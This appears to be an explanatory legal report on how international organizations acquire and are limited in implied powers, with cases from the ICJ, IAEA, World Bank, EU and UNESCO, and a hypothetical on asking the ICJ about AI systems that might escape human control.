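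Koroma also rejected the majority's account of the UN system. He accepted that disarmament and the use of force belong to the UN and not to its agencies. But he argued that the Charter also gives the General Assembly responsibilities for health, so its drafters must have expected the work of different bodies to overlap. If every overlap counted as encroachment, even the Security Council would be encroaching when it dealt with humanitarian relief. He would have allowed the WHO to rely on implied powers, because it had worked on the effects of weapons of mass destruction since the 1960s and needed legal guidance to do its job. He called the majority's view "unduly formalistic and narrow".

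The other dissenters also read the question more narrowly than the majority. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen took it to cover only breaches of international law that would also breach the WHO Constitution. Judge Christopher Weeramantry divided it into duties concerning health, duties concerning the environment and duties under the WHO Constitution, and found that all three fell within the WHO's legitimate concerns. Even Judge Raymond Ranjeva, who voted with the majority, blamed the structure of the question for the result.

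The majority's position has a good defense. War, poverty, traffic and the weather all affect health. If an effect on health were enough, the WHO could ask the Court about the legality of almost anything, as could every other agency with an equally broad subject. The departure from earlier cases is also smaller than it looks. Those cases concerned the UN, whose purposes are far wider than the WHO's, and the Court had already said in 1949 that an organization's rights depend on its own purposes. The refusal also deprived nobody of an answer, since the General Assembly had asked as well. This point is weaker than the others, because the General Assembly will not always be willing to ask.

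The judges disagreed about whether a question about health duties can be separated from a question about the law of war. The text of the request supports the majority, since it referred to a state's obligations under international law in general. Koroma's own opinion does too, because his list of the rules he thought the Court should have applied begins with the Hague and Geneva Conventions, which govern the conduct of war. Shahabuddeen's reading avoids this difficulty, but it requires the Court to answer a much narrower question than the one the World Health Assembly asked.

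This reflects a disagreement about prevention. The majority thought that an agency's job consists of the measures it can take itself. The dissenters thought that an agency that can do little after a catastrophe has a legitimate interest in whatever might prevent one. Their position is attractive when the harm is irreversible, but it would give the widest mandates to the agencies least able to deal with a catastrophe's consequences.

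### The recognized limits

The 1996 opinion is the clearest authority for some limits on implied powers, and others come from different cases. Gadkowski (2022), in *Limitations to the Implied Powers of International Organizations*, warns that a complete list is hard to draw up, partly because treaties often state an organization's purposes ambiguously. Five limits are widely recognized.

| Limit | What it rules out | Main authority |
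|---|---|---|
| Express prohibition | A power that the founding treaty forbids | The 1927 Danube opinion, which allowed full use of a function only where the statute imposed no restriction |
| Powers given to another organ or organization | Taking over a role that the treaty assigns elsewhere | The 1950 opinion on admission to the UN, and the 1996 WHO opinion |
| The organization's purposes | A new task outside the interests that states entrusted to it | The 1996 WHO opinion |
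| Necessity | A power that would be useful but is not essential | The 1949 *Reparation* opinion |
| State sovereignty | Restrictions on states that they have not accepted | The 1962 *Certain Expenses* opinion, which said that members keep their freedom in matters they have not entrusted to the UN |

An express prohibition is the easiest limit to apply. UNESCO's constitution, for example, bars the organization from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. A treaty can also exclude a power without expressly forbidding it. Judge Lucio Moreno Quintana argued in 1962 that an organization may not invoke implied powers where its express powers already cover the situation. So if a treaty allows inspections with the host state's consent, the organization would find it very hard to argue that it also has an implied power to inspect without consent.

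In the 1950 case, the Court protected the division of work between organs. Under the Charter, the General Assembly admits new members on the recommendation of the Security Council. The Assembly asked whether it could admit a state that the Council had not recommended, and the Court said no because this would have left the Council with almost no role in admissions. In 1962, however, the Court allowed the Assembly to finance peacekeeping, even though the Council has primary responsibility for peace. Gadkowski cites a formula by the scholar A. I. L. Campbell that fits both results. An implied power must not "substantially encroach on, detract from, or nullify other powers". Some overlap is therefore lawful, but it is difficult to decide when an encroachment is substantial.

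Necessity is the least predictable of the five. The lawyer Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Gadkowski quotes, thought that "essential" in the Court's opinions means "something more than important, but less than indispensably requisite", which leaves judges a lot of discretion. Judge André Gros objected in 1971 that relying on necessity amounts to admitting that no legal justification exists.

Gadkowski adds that an organization may not imply a power to break fundamental rules of international law, such as the duty to respect human rights. Few people would dispute this limit, but the judicial support for it is indirect. It comes from a broad reading of the Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia, in which the judges told states to avoid treaty relations with South Africa over the territory it was occupying, but made an exception for humanitarian treaties whose suspension might hurt Namibians.

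Even when a treaty expressly allows an organization to fill gaps in its powers, that permission has limits. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU create powers that the treaties do not provide if they are necessary to achieve a treaty objective. Under a declaration attached to the treaties, the EU may not use the article to widen its powers beyond the treaties' general framework or, in effect, to amend the treaties.

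### Can an organization imply a power to impose new duties?

Gadkowski writes that powers which limit the exercise of state sovereignty "cannot be presumed", but that organizations have much more freedom to imply powers over their internal affairs. If that is right, an organization whose treaty lets it only advise cannot claim an implied power to command. The classic opinions are consistent with this, since none of them gave an organization an unwritten power to place a new obligation on its members. But these cases are few, and organizations have seldom asked a court for more, so the record partly reflects their own caution.

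The first of two apparent exceptions is the Namibia opinion. The Security Council had declared South Africa's presence in the territory illegal, and the Court held that UN members had to stop treating South Africa as entitled to act for Namibia. The Charter does not mention a power to impose that duty, and the judges relied on the Council's general responsibility for peace. However, members had already agreed in writing, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. The Court implied only the range of subjects on which the Council could bind them.

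The second exception comes from European law. In 1971 the European Court of Justice held that the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had an unwritten power to make treaties on road transport because it had adopted common rules on the subject. Member states lost the freedom to make their own treaties affecting those rules, although no clause of the founding treaty expressly took it away. But the Community, too, had an express power to make binding rules and a court with authority to interpret them.

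The claim therefore holds in a slightly narrower form. If a treaty gives an organization a power to bind states, a court may extend that power to areas the text does not mention, but in none of the leading cases did a court create a power to bind where the treaty had granted only a power to recommend. An organization that can require its members to report on one subject therefore has some prospect of extending that duty to a related subject, while one that can only invite reports has very little prospect of making them compulsory.

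States can still acquire unexpected duties when a court interprets a treaty they have ratified. The ILO convention in the 2026 case dates from 1948 and does not mention strikes, but the Court found, by ten votes to four, that it protects the right to strike, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). Because this duty came from the treaty, the ILO did not need any implied power over the states. A government worried about growing obligations should therefore examine vague wording in the treaties it joins as closely as the powers of the organization that sponsors them.

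In the same opinion, the International Court of Justice considered whether later practice had established the parties' agreement that the convention protects strikes. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the ILO supervisory bodies' view that it does, but the Court held that persistent opposition from a number of states was enough to prevent that finding. It also held that statements by an organization's supervisory bodies are not in themselves practice of that kind. The objectors still lost, because the Court concluded from the ordinary meaning of the text that the convention protects strikes, and used the practice to confirm this.

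### Who can enforce the limits?

No court has general power to review what international organizations do. The International Court of Justice gives advisory opinions only on request, and a majority that has just voted for a doubtful measure has little reason to ask for one. A single state that believes an organization has exceeded its powers usually cannot bring the organization before the Court. National courts are seldom an alternative, because organizations are normally immune from their jurisdiction.

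The 1996 case was an exception that depended on its circumstances. Following *Certain Expenses*, the judges accepted that the World Health Assembly could make the initial judgment about its own competence. But the Court also had to interpret the WHO Constitution to decide whether it had jurisdiction to answer the Assembly's question. If the Assembly had declared nuclear weapons unlawful without requesting an advisory opinion, no court would have reviewed the declaration.

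Some founding treaties provide more. The WHO Constitution has a procedure for disputes between states over its meaning. Under the ILO Constitution, any question about interpreting the constitution or an ILO convention "shall be referred for decision" to the International Court of Justice. In the strike case, one participant argued that the ILO should settle the disagreement internally, but the judges found that nothing obliged it to exhaust its own procedures first. The EU goes furthest, with a court that can annul the acts of its institutions.

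When organizations do ask the Court for advice, they may accept an unwelcome answer. In 1960 the Court advised that the UN's maritime organization, then called IMCO, had broken its founding treaty by leaving Liberia and Panama off its safety committee, even though they had two of the world's largest merchant fleets. The members dissolved the committee and elected a new one. But the process is slow. The Court took almost three years to refuse the WHO's request and two and a half years to answer the ILO, which had asked it to treat the matter as urgent. An AI model that was new when an organization asked its question would probably be obsolete by the time the Court answered.

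In most cases the members have to enforce the limits. They can vote against a measure, record an objection, withhold money or ignore the result. They can also listen to the organization's lawyers, though the World Health Assembly did not in 1993. These methods favor large states. The Soviet Union and France could refuse to pay for peacekeeping without serious consequences, but a small country that depends on an organization's help is much less free to protest.

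### A hypothetical question about AI

Suppose that the WHO's members become alarmed about AI systems that might escape human control, and the World Health Assembly votes to ask the International Court of Justice whether training such a system is lawful. The members reason that such a system could disable hospitals or help release a pathogen, and that no health service could repair the damage afterwards.

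The WHO has the General Assembly's authorization to ask for opinions, so it meets the first condition. The question must also be a legal one. "Is it too dangerous to train this system?" would fail, because the answer depends on engineering and politics. "Does a state breach its obligations under international law if it permits the training?" is a legal question. It refers to states because international law places few duties directly on companies.

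The remaining condition is the scope of the WHO's activities, and here the wording decides the outcome.

| Hypothetical question from the WHO | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a state breach international law if it permits the training of an AI system that may escape human control? | Fails | It concerns the legality of a dangerous activity, and the WHO's functions do not depend on that |
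| In view of the effects on health, would a state that permits such training breach international law, including the WHO Constitution? | Fails | It copies the form of the 1993 question |
| Does a state that permits such training breach the WHO Constitution? | Probably fails | The WHO may not seek an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions |
| Is the WHO or another UN agency the competent body for AI safety? | Fails | The WHO's agreement with the UN excludes questions about relations between agencies |
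| May the WHO recommend plans for keeping hospitals running if an AI system disables their computers? | Probably passes | It concerns the WHO's own power to deal with effects on health |
| Must states notify the WHO of a disease outbreak that an AI system has caused? | Probably passes | It concerns duties under the WHO's own health regulations, much as the ILO asked about its own convention |

The third question is the closest. Shahabuddeen would probably have accepted it, since it concerns only the duties of WHO members under the WHO's own treaty. The majority was stricter, and held that referring to the WHO Constitution did not make the 1993 question one the WHO could ask, because the use of nuclear weapons was outside its functions. A lawyer for the WHO could reply that the reference was only an addition to a general question about legality in 1993, whereas here it is the whole question.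 That argument is reasonable, but the Court would have to soften what it said in 1996 to accept it.

The lawyer would have one advantage that the WHO lacked in the nuclear case, because no treaty assigns the training of AI systems to a particular body unless the system is a weapon. In the nuclear case, the majority could point to the Charter, which gives disarmament to the UN. The WHO would therefore be less likely to encroach on another organization's work, but the lack of a responsible body would not by itself give the WHO authority. It would still have to show that the question has a sufficient connection with its own functions, and its argument about prevention would be the one that failed in 1996.

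Another agency might do better with a question closer to its own work. The ILO, for example, could probably ask whether one of its safety conventions protects employees who work alongside an unreliable AI system. Answers to these narrower questions would not establish whether a company may train a system that could escape control.

The General Assembly could put that question to the Court directly, because it is not confined to a particular field. It asked the Court about nuclear weapons and later about the obligations of states concerning climate change, on which the Court delivered its opinion in July 2025. The Court may still decline a request for "compelling reasons", and Koroma gives insufficiently established facts as one example. Experts disagree about how likely an AI system is to escape control, so the judges might answer only in conditional terms, for instance by saying what a state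 must do once it knows that a system on its territory poses a serious risk to other countries. Such an opinion would be advisory and cover only existing duties, so it would not give any organization the power to inspect a laboratory.

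## How have organizations grown beyond their first mandates?

Courts rarely enforce the limits of an organization's powers, so much depends on how far existing texts can be reinterpreted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the World Bank and the European Community all grew through reinterpretation, but each also needed things that it could not provide.

### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

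The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that states do not divert it to weapons. Its founding treaty gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material. But joining the agency does not commit a state to inspections, as *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains. A state accepts them by concluding a separate safeguards agreement, which non-members can also do.

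The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1970 requires states without such weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state reports its material and facilities, and inspectors verify the report. The IAEA has acknowledged that for decades its system focused mainly on what states had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while its safeguards agreement was in force.

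In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, an executive body of member states, reinterpreted the standard safeguards agreement. It affirmed that the agency had the right and the duty to verify that a state's declarations were "complete" as well as "correct". The text supported this, since it applied safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use, not only to what a state had reported. The agreement also required states to supply design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material entered a new facility, and the Board now interpreted this to mean as soon as the state decided to build.

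The right to check completeness was of limited use because inspectors could routinely visit only agreed points in declared facilities. In December 1993 the staff therefore presented Programme 93+2, a two-year study of stronger methods. By mid-1995 they had divided their proposals into Part 1, measures that existing agreements allowed, and Part 2, measures that required states to grant additional legal authority. The table gives the main examples from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) and from Rockwood.

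| Subject | Existing authority (Part 1) | New authority (Part 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Questions about national accounting systems and closed facilities, and better analysis of all available data | Declarations on the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on research and sensitive exports |
| Environmental samples | At places that inspectors already visited | At other locations |
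| Access | Routine inspections without notice | Any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and some sites without nuclear material |

Most of Part 1 concerned what inspectors did in places they could already enter. An inspector allowed into an enrichment plant can also wipe a surface and send the dust to a laboratory, where traces of highly enriched uranium would reveal undeclared work. The agreements did not mention such samples, but taking them was a way to use the power to verify. Under Part 2, inspectors would go to places where the agreements gave them no regular right of entry, and states would have to report activities they had never promised to disclose.

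In June 1995 the Board "took note" of the plan to begin Part 1. Rockwood treats this as agreement with the staff's legal analysis, although the Board also wanted the staff to consult states and clarify their concerns. Cooperation was slow. The IAEA sent 59 states and two regional inspection systems a questionnaire about how they accounted for nuclear material. It asked for replies by the end of February 1996 but had received only 25 by the end of July.

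The staff drafted a protocol for Part 2. Delegates from 61 states began negotiating it in July 1996, and the Board approved it as the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The approval did not bind any state, because each had to accept its own protocol. According to the IAEA, 141 states had one in force on 31 March 2023.

Governments still disagree about how voluntary the protocol is. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, the United States, Britain and others regard it as "an integral part" of the safeguards system. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, replies that states must not turn voluntary commitments into legal obligations.

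Iran has tested both routes. In 2007 it stopped applying the 1992 rule on early design information, and the agency replied that a state could not drop the rule on its own. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it for two periods, but never ratified it. When Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, inspectors lost the extra access the protocol had given them.

Reinterpreting the existing agreements was much faster than adopting the protocol. The Board reinterpreted them within a year of the discovery in Iraq, and the new reading applied to every state with an agreement. The Board approved the protocol six years after the discovery, and a quarter of a century later it still did not cover every state. But only the protocol gave inspectors regular access to places outside the declared facilities, where a hidden program is most likely to be. Similarly, if states had authorized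 an AI safety body to test the models that companies submit, it could probably improve the tests without new consent, but it would need new consent to search data centers for models that nobody had submitted.

### The World Bank and governance

The World Bank's founders tried to keep it from expanding into politics. The 1944 articles of agreement of its original lending arm forbid the bank and its officers to "interfere in the political affairs of any member" and require them to base their decisions only on economic considerations.

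By the late 1980s, many of the World Bank's staff had concluded that loans were failing because of how borrowers governed. A 1989 bank report on Africa described a crisis of governance. In a December 1990 memorandum, Ibrahim Shihata, the bank's general counsel, considered what the bank could lawfully do about this. He reasoned that an issue was not off limits merely because it had a political side. The bank could deal with civil service reform, public accounting and the legal system where these had a clear effect on economic development, but it could not judge a country's form of government or favor a political party.

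The executive directors, who represent the member states, accepted this approach, and the bank later extended it to corruption. James Wolfensohn, who became president in 1995, recalled being advised that the subject was too political to mention. In 1996 he publicly called corruption a cancer and presented it as an economic problem. The bank adopted a strategy against it the following year.

Two features of the bank made this easier than it would be elsewhere. First, its articles let the executive directors decide disputes over what the articles mean, with an appeal to the Board of Governors, on which every member sits. A borrower that thought the bank had become political therefore had to complain to the bodies that had approved the policy. Second, the bank lent money, so it could write governance reforms into its loan agreements. A borrower legally consented to the reforms by signing, though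 a government short of cash may have little choice.

Shihata's method could not remove a limit that the World Bank's articles stated precisely, such as the requirement of a government guarantee for any loan to a private company. States set up the International Finance Corporation by a separate treaty in 1956 to finance companies without such a guarantee. They created the International Development Association in 1960 to lend to the poorest countries on easier terms. In 1990, when governments wanted a bank that would openly support multiparty democracy in the former communist countries, they founded the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development instead of reinterpreting the World Bank's articles, and wrote this aim into the first article of the new bank's treaty.

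Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, made the best-known criticism of its growth in "The World Bank's Mission Creep" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2001). She argued that the bank had collected so many aims that nobody could manage it, and that calls for reform tended to add more. Her criticism is mainly about bad management, and it could be right even if Shihata's legal reasoning was sound, because dozens of tasks may each fit the bank's articles and still be more than one organization can do well.

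### The European Community and its treaties with outsiders

Unlike the World Bank, the European Community had a court that could rule on its growth. The court interpreted the founding treaty boldly from the start. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963) it held that people could rely on certain treaty provisions in their national courts, and in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) it held that Community law prevailed over national law. Clark points out that the treaty states neither rule explicitly, and that three of the six member states argued against the first. The treaty already had a procedure for dealing with governments that broke its rules, so Clark considers the new doctrines useful but not necessary.

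The ERTA case on road transport (AETR in French) applied similar reasoning to relations with other countries. In 1962 five of the Community's six members signed a European agreement on the working hours of truck and bus crews, but too few states ratified it. Negotiations on a new version began in 1967. Meanwhile, in March 1969, the Community adopted its own regulation on driving and rest periods. A year later, the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, settled a common position for the final talks and left the six states to conclude the agreement themselves. The Commission, the Community's executive, asked the court to annul this decision.

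The Commission accepted that the Community had only the powers the treaty gave it. But the treaty provided for a common transport policy and let the Council adopt "any other appropriate provisions" to carry it out. The Commission argued that it would be unreasonable to create such a policy without the means to deal with other countries, since so much transport crosses borders. The Council replied mainly that there was nothing to annul, because its members had coordinated their positions and the Council had merely taken note.

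The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, AETR, Case 22/70* (1971) supported the Commission on the principle. The judges held that when the Community adopted common rules on a subject, it gained an unwritten power to make treaties on that subject, and its members lost their freedom to do so. By this reasoning, the Community had acquired the power when it passed the 1969 regulation. The court's advocate-general, who advises the judges, had urged them not to recognize such a power, which he compared to the implied powers of the US federal government.

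The Commission still lost the case. The negotiations had begun before the Community acquired its power, and the judges held that the states could therefore finish them if they acted together in the Community's interest. The court thus established a far-reaching rule without upsetting the agreement that led to the dispute.

The court found a limit 25 years later. The Council wanted to know whether the Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main treaty, which has its own court. The founding treaty had no article on this. According to the text published by Lexploria, a legal research service, the Council considered human rights a "horizontal principle" that formed part of the Community's objectives. It therefore proposed to rely on Article 235, the predecessor of today's gap-filling clause, Article 352.

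The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Opinion 2/94* (1996). As the legal scholar Masło summarizes it, the treaty gave the Community no general power, express or implied, to make rules or conclude agreements on human rights. Article 235 could not supply that power either. Joining the convention would have placed the Community under another institution's system of control, and the judges thought a change of such constitutional importance required a treaty amendment.

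The two rulings are compatible. In ERTA, the Community had written detailed rules on driving hours and needed to protect them from conflicting agreements. In 1996, it had no general power to legislate on human rights from which a treaty-making power could follow. It respected human rights in everything it did, but an organization does not gain authority over a subject by observing a principle in its work.

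The EU's members gave it the authority it had lacked to join the European Convention on Human Rights through the Treaty of Lisbon, which took effect in December 2009 and directs the EU to join. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice found that the draft accession agreement conflicted with the EU treaties, partly because it did not protect the court's own role. Members can agree to give an organization a new power, but a new task must still fit with the organization's existing rules.

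### A study of 234 organizations

These famous cases may be a poor guide to how organizations usually grow. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, examines 234 organizations and argues that their officials follow the interests of the most powerful member state. Senior officials want secure budgets and important work, and both depend on that state's attention. So they move staff toward the issues it cares about, often without instructions, and away from those issues when it loses interest.

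Founding treaties rarely change, so Liu measured growth through hiring, using 630,500 job advertisements from 2007 to 2024. Liu sorted 3,106 of them by subject and trained a language model on these to classify the rest into 27 categories, including AI. An advertisement that covers agriculture, development and trade counts as one third for each. An organization's "focus" on a subject is the average of these shares across all its advertisements in a quarter. A score of 0.18 for transport means that the average new job is 18 percent about transport.

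By one measure, only about 60 percent of the IAEA's work concerns energy. Much of the rest deals with health, the environment and agriculture, including the use of nuclear techniques to develop new seeds. UNESCO focuses less on education than it once did, although education is still one of its formal purposes.

Liu then used a difference-in-differences design. This method compares how much two groups change after an event, on the assumption that they would otherwise have changed in parallel. One group consisted of organizations that a new issue could plausibly affect, and the other of organizations far removed from it. In simplified form, the model is:

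focus = β × (exposed organization × after the event) + organization effect + quarter effect + error

The organization effect controls for permanent differences between organizations, and the quarter effect controls for trends common to all of them. β then estimates how much the event changed the exposed group's focus.

The event for AI was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and for climate it was the negotiation of the Paris Agreement in 2015. Liu defined an organization's leading state as the member with the largest economy, and measured the priority that state gave an issue by how often it mentioned the issue in its speeches to the UN General Assembly. A third test took Donald Trump's election in November 2016 as a sign that the United States would care less about climate, and compared organizations led by the United States with those led by other states.

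| Event | Organizations | Estimated change in focus |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | Leading state gave AI more priority | Up 23.7 percentage points on telecommunications and AI |
| Release of ChatGPT | Leading state did not | No significant change |
| Paris negotiations | Leading state gave climate more priority | Up 27.5 points on climate |
| Paris negotiations | Leading state did not | No significant change |
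| Trump's election | US-led development organizations | Down 26.1 points on climate |
| Trump's election | All US-led organizations | Down 8.6 points, not statistically significant |

Liu also asked whether states had caused the expansion by paying for it. If they had, money earmarked for climate should have arrived before the new jobs. Records of 342,812 earmarked contributions, matched to 90 organizations, showed no such pattern. In interviews, 14 people with experience of 11 organizations described senior officials who anticipated what powerful members wanted. One said that a senior leader at the ILO saw the organization's future in climate work rather than labor issues. These findings make it less likely that donors drove the growth with earmarked money, though a government can also press an organization through its governing board or in private.

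The AI result is weaker than it first appears. Few advertisements concerned AI, so Liu combined AI and telecommunications into one category. AI accounts for well under 1 percent of all work in Liu's data, so most of the 23.7 points probably reflects telecommunications jobs, some of which may be ordinary digital work. A before-and-after test without a comparison group gave increases of 10.7 to 27.8 points, depending on the period, and the lowest figure was not statistically significant.

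The test also covers fewer leading states than organizations. In 48 organizations, the leading state gave AI more priority. Almost all of these organizations are European, and Germany has the largest economy in most of them. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time, which could explain new digital jobs even if officials were not trying to please Germany. The result held when Liu excluded the European Commission, but many other EU agencies remained in the group.

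The United States also mentioned AI in its speeches, but Liu classified it as not giving priority to global AI governance because it favored decentralized regulation and industry self-regulation. That describes US policy reasonably well but departs from the study's own measure. Liu also put the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union in the group with no significant change. UNESCO and the OECD had both adopted AI recommendations before ChatGPT existed, so a test that starts in late 2022 would miss their entry into the field.

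The climate results are limited because the comparison group for the Paris test contains only four organizations, and the estimates for the preceding quarters are too imprecise to show whether the groups had been moving in parallel. In the election test, UNESCO counts as an organization not led by the United States. The United States had lost its vote there over unpaid dues, but it was still a member in 2016.

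An organization can also advertise new kinds of jobs without gaining new legal powers. A bank that hires AI specialists, for example, may be supervising the same loans with better tools. The study gives good evidence that organizations change what their staff do without changing their treaties, and some evidence that they follow powerful members. The exact percentages are much less certain, and the claim that organizations contract when a leading state loses interest is based on one election.

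### Is the growth a good thing?

One argument for growth is that organizations must adapt to survive. Liu recounts that demand for loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) fell in the 2000s, and that its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, spoke of the need to "keep the IMF relevant". Strauss-Kahn had an obvious interest in saying this, but the 2008 financial crisis soon brought borrowers back, and governments were then glad to have a working institution.

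Speed is a stronger argument for expanding an existing organization's work instead of creating a new one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank began financing health services and vaccines. Its president, Jin Liqun, said the pandemic had helped its shareholders see that a bank building infrastructure should not neglect health care. Governments could hardly have negotiated a new health bank in the middle of the pandemic.

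Liu argues that once an organization has capable staff in a new field, states may find it cheaper to use them than to build that expertise elsewhere. Japan, for example, has used the Asian Development Bank to support low-carbon projects in the region through a Japanese credit scheme. But other members may find an organization less attractive if it can serve a powerful member's policy so easily.

The main legal objection is Clark's point about consent. If an organization pursues goals other than the agreed ones, its members are funding work they did not agree to. If Liu's findings hold, this objection is stronger, because the new goals would be those of the strongest member rather than the membership as a whole.

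The other objections are practical. The senior staff Liu interviewed worried that expansion duplicates work and makes organizations compete where they should coordinate. It also uses up limited resources. Staff numbers in the UN system grow by only about 3 percent a year, so new subjects tend to displace old ones. One IMF interviewee complained that the fund was hiring climate economists in place of traditional macroeconomists.

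In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior US Treasury official under President Joe Biden, raised the problem of organizations working in areas where they have little expertise, saying that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". The Biden administration wanted more international work on climate, so he was objecting to the IMF's role rather than to the work itself.

Weak consent from member governments hardly matters when an organization only gives advice, because they are free to ignore it. But if its staff have little expertise, the advice can still do harm, because governments may follow bad advice from an organization they respect. When an organization makes demands on its members, expert staff do not make up for a lack of consent.

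### How states push back

When an organization expands beyond its mandate, states often start by warning it. Liu's interviewees said that the United States repeatedly told the ILO to stay away from climate work unrelated to labor, and resisted when the IMF's leaders wanted to work on vaccines. In April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that work on climate, gender and social policy was crowding out the IMF's main tasks.

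These warnings carry weight because member states fund the organizations. States can limit an organization's general budget, or earmark their contributions for subjects they choose. Earmarking can also encourage growth, because a single rich member can pay for work that the others never requested. Withholding compulsory dues is harsher, and large members are best placed to do it, as the dispute over peacekeeping costs showed.

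A mandate review is a more orderly method. In 2024, after years of US complaints, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined how the fund had applied its mandate to new subjects. A former senior IMF official told Liu that the mandate had not changed, only the view of which subjects were critical to a country's economy. With this approach, according to an Australian Treasury paper, "the challenge is knowing when to stop", because almost anything can affect an economy.

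The UN began a wider review in 2025 as part of UN80, a reform program that Guterres launched for the organization's eightieth anniversary. A mandate here is a task that member states have given the UN in a resolution. The review found that the UN system had supported 27,000 meetings in 2024 and that the Secretariat had produced 1,100 reports, many of which had few readers. Most of this growth came from successive resolutions that member states voted for, rather than from officials interpreting the Charter broadly.

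This growth is also hard to reverse. The Secretary-General can recommend ending a mandate, but only the body that adopted it can do so, and nearly every mandate has a government that cares about it. The General Assembly began a similar review in 2006 and abandoned it two years later, having achieved little. UN80 has been under more pressure because unpaid contributions have left the UN short of cash. But a review driven by a lack of money may cut whatever is easiest to cut, even if other work is further from the organization's purpose.

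National courts occasionally object too. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a ruling by the European Court of Justice that approved a European Central Bank bond-buying program. As Clark notes, the complaint was that the bank had exceeded its monetary policy mandate. The bank supplied further reasons, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued. Few organizations face this risk, because most do not make rules that national courts have to apply.

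A member state's last resort is to leave an organization. Clark lists several US moves during Trump's first term, including notices of withdrawal from the WHO and UNESCO and an abandoned attempt to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. The threat to leave the postal union led the other members to let the United States set its own delivery charges sooner, so it stayed.

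In his second term Trump went much further, ordering withdrawal on 7 January 2026 from 66 international organizations and other bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN, including the UN's climate convention. The US left the WHO later that month and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of the year. The administration described many of the 66 as wasteful, redundant or contrary to US interests. Some of these complaints are about mandate creep, but others concern bodies that were doing what their founders intended. The climate convention, for instance, has dealt with climate change since states adopted it in 1992.

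Withdrawal protects a state from future obligations, but it is a poor way to keep an organization within its mandate. The departing state loses its vote, and the remaining members may approve the work it opposed. Its funding also ends, which can stop the original projects as well as the disputed ones. If Liu is right about what drives officials, the remaining officials will turn to the interests of whichever member is now the largest.

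## What can UNESCO do about catastrophic AI risk?

UNESCO can bring governments together to discuss catastrophic AI risk, recommend safeguards, and draft a treaty for states to join. It cannot inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model. In September 2026 its director-general, Khaled el-Enany, proposed a role within those limits when he said UNESCO could become "a true moderator" of the worldwide debate on the risks of AI, according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). That week UNESCO and Saudi Arabia hosted officials, companies and researchers in Riyadh at the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, as *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (杨, 2026) reports.

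### What the constitution allows

Under Article I of its 1945 founding treaty, the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), UNESCO exists to contribute to peace and security by getting countries to work together in education, science and culture. Preventing an AI catastrophe arguably serves peace and security, and AI research is certainly science. But the clause limits UNESCO to pursuing peace and security through that cooperation, so it cannot take on the work of a security body merely because that work would also promote peace.

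The functions that follow are mild, such as recommending agreements and suggesting educational methods. The most useful for AI safety is encouraging cooperation "in all branches of intellectual activity", including exchanges of researchers and publications.

Article I also prohibits UNESCO from intervening in matters "essentially within" its members' domestic jurisdiction. The stated aim is to protect the members' independence, cultures and educational systems, but the prohibition is not limited to schools and culture. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the scope of domestic jurisdiction depends on the development of international relations, so a subject stops being purely domestic once a state has accepted international obligations on it. Few states have accepted such obligations on how companies train AI models. UNESCO would hardly be intervening if it issued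 a general recommendation to all members, but it would be if it carried out an uninvited inspection.

The General Conference sets UNESCO's policies, and each member has one vote. Under Article IV(4), the Conference can adopt recommendations by a simple majority of the members present and voting, but international conventions need a two-thirds majority. UNESCO has 194 members, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*. If all of them voted, a recommendation would need 98 votes and a convention 130.

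Neither vote obliges a member to follow the text. But every member is legally required to submit it to its "competent authorities", usually whoever can legislate on the subject, within a year of the end of the session. Members must also report to UNESCO on what they did about it. These duties apply even to a government that voted against the text, though it can fulfill them by sending a recommendation to its parliament and reporting that parliament did nothing. The duties still give local supporters of a recommendation an occasion to ask for a law.

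### The 2021 recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) on 23 November 2021. The first paragraph limits the Recommendation to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", as the principle of speciality would require anyway. Members apply it "on a voluntary basis".

The provisions closest to catastrophic risk concern safety and human oversight. The text calls for preventing and eliminating safety risks and vulnerabilities to attack throughout an AI system's life cycle, which begins with research and so includes models not yet released. Under the recommendation, developers should broadly test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market. Governments and international organizations should also develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety", so that compliance can be assessed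 objectively. Many AI safety researchers now want something similar, but the recommendation sets no such levels itself.

UNESCO's members agreed that "final human determination should apply" to decisions that may be irreversible or involve life and death. They also agreed that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. People may cede control in limited contexts, but the choice and the responsibility for it remain theirs.

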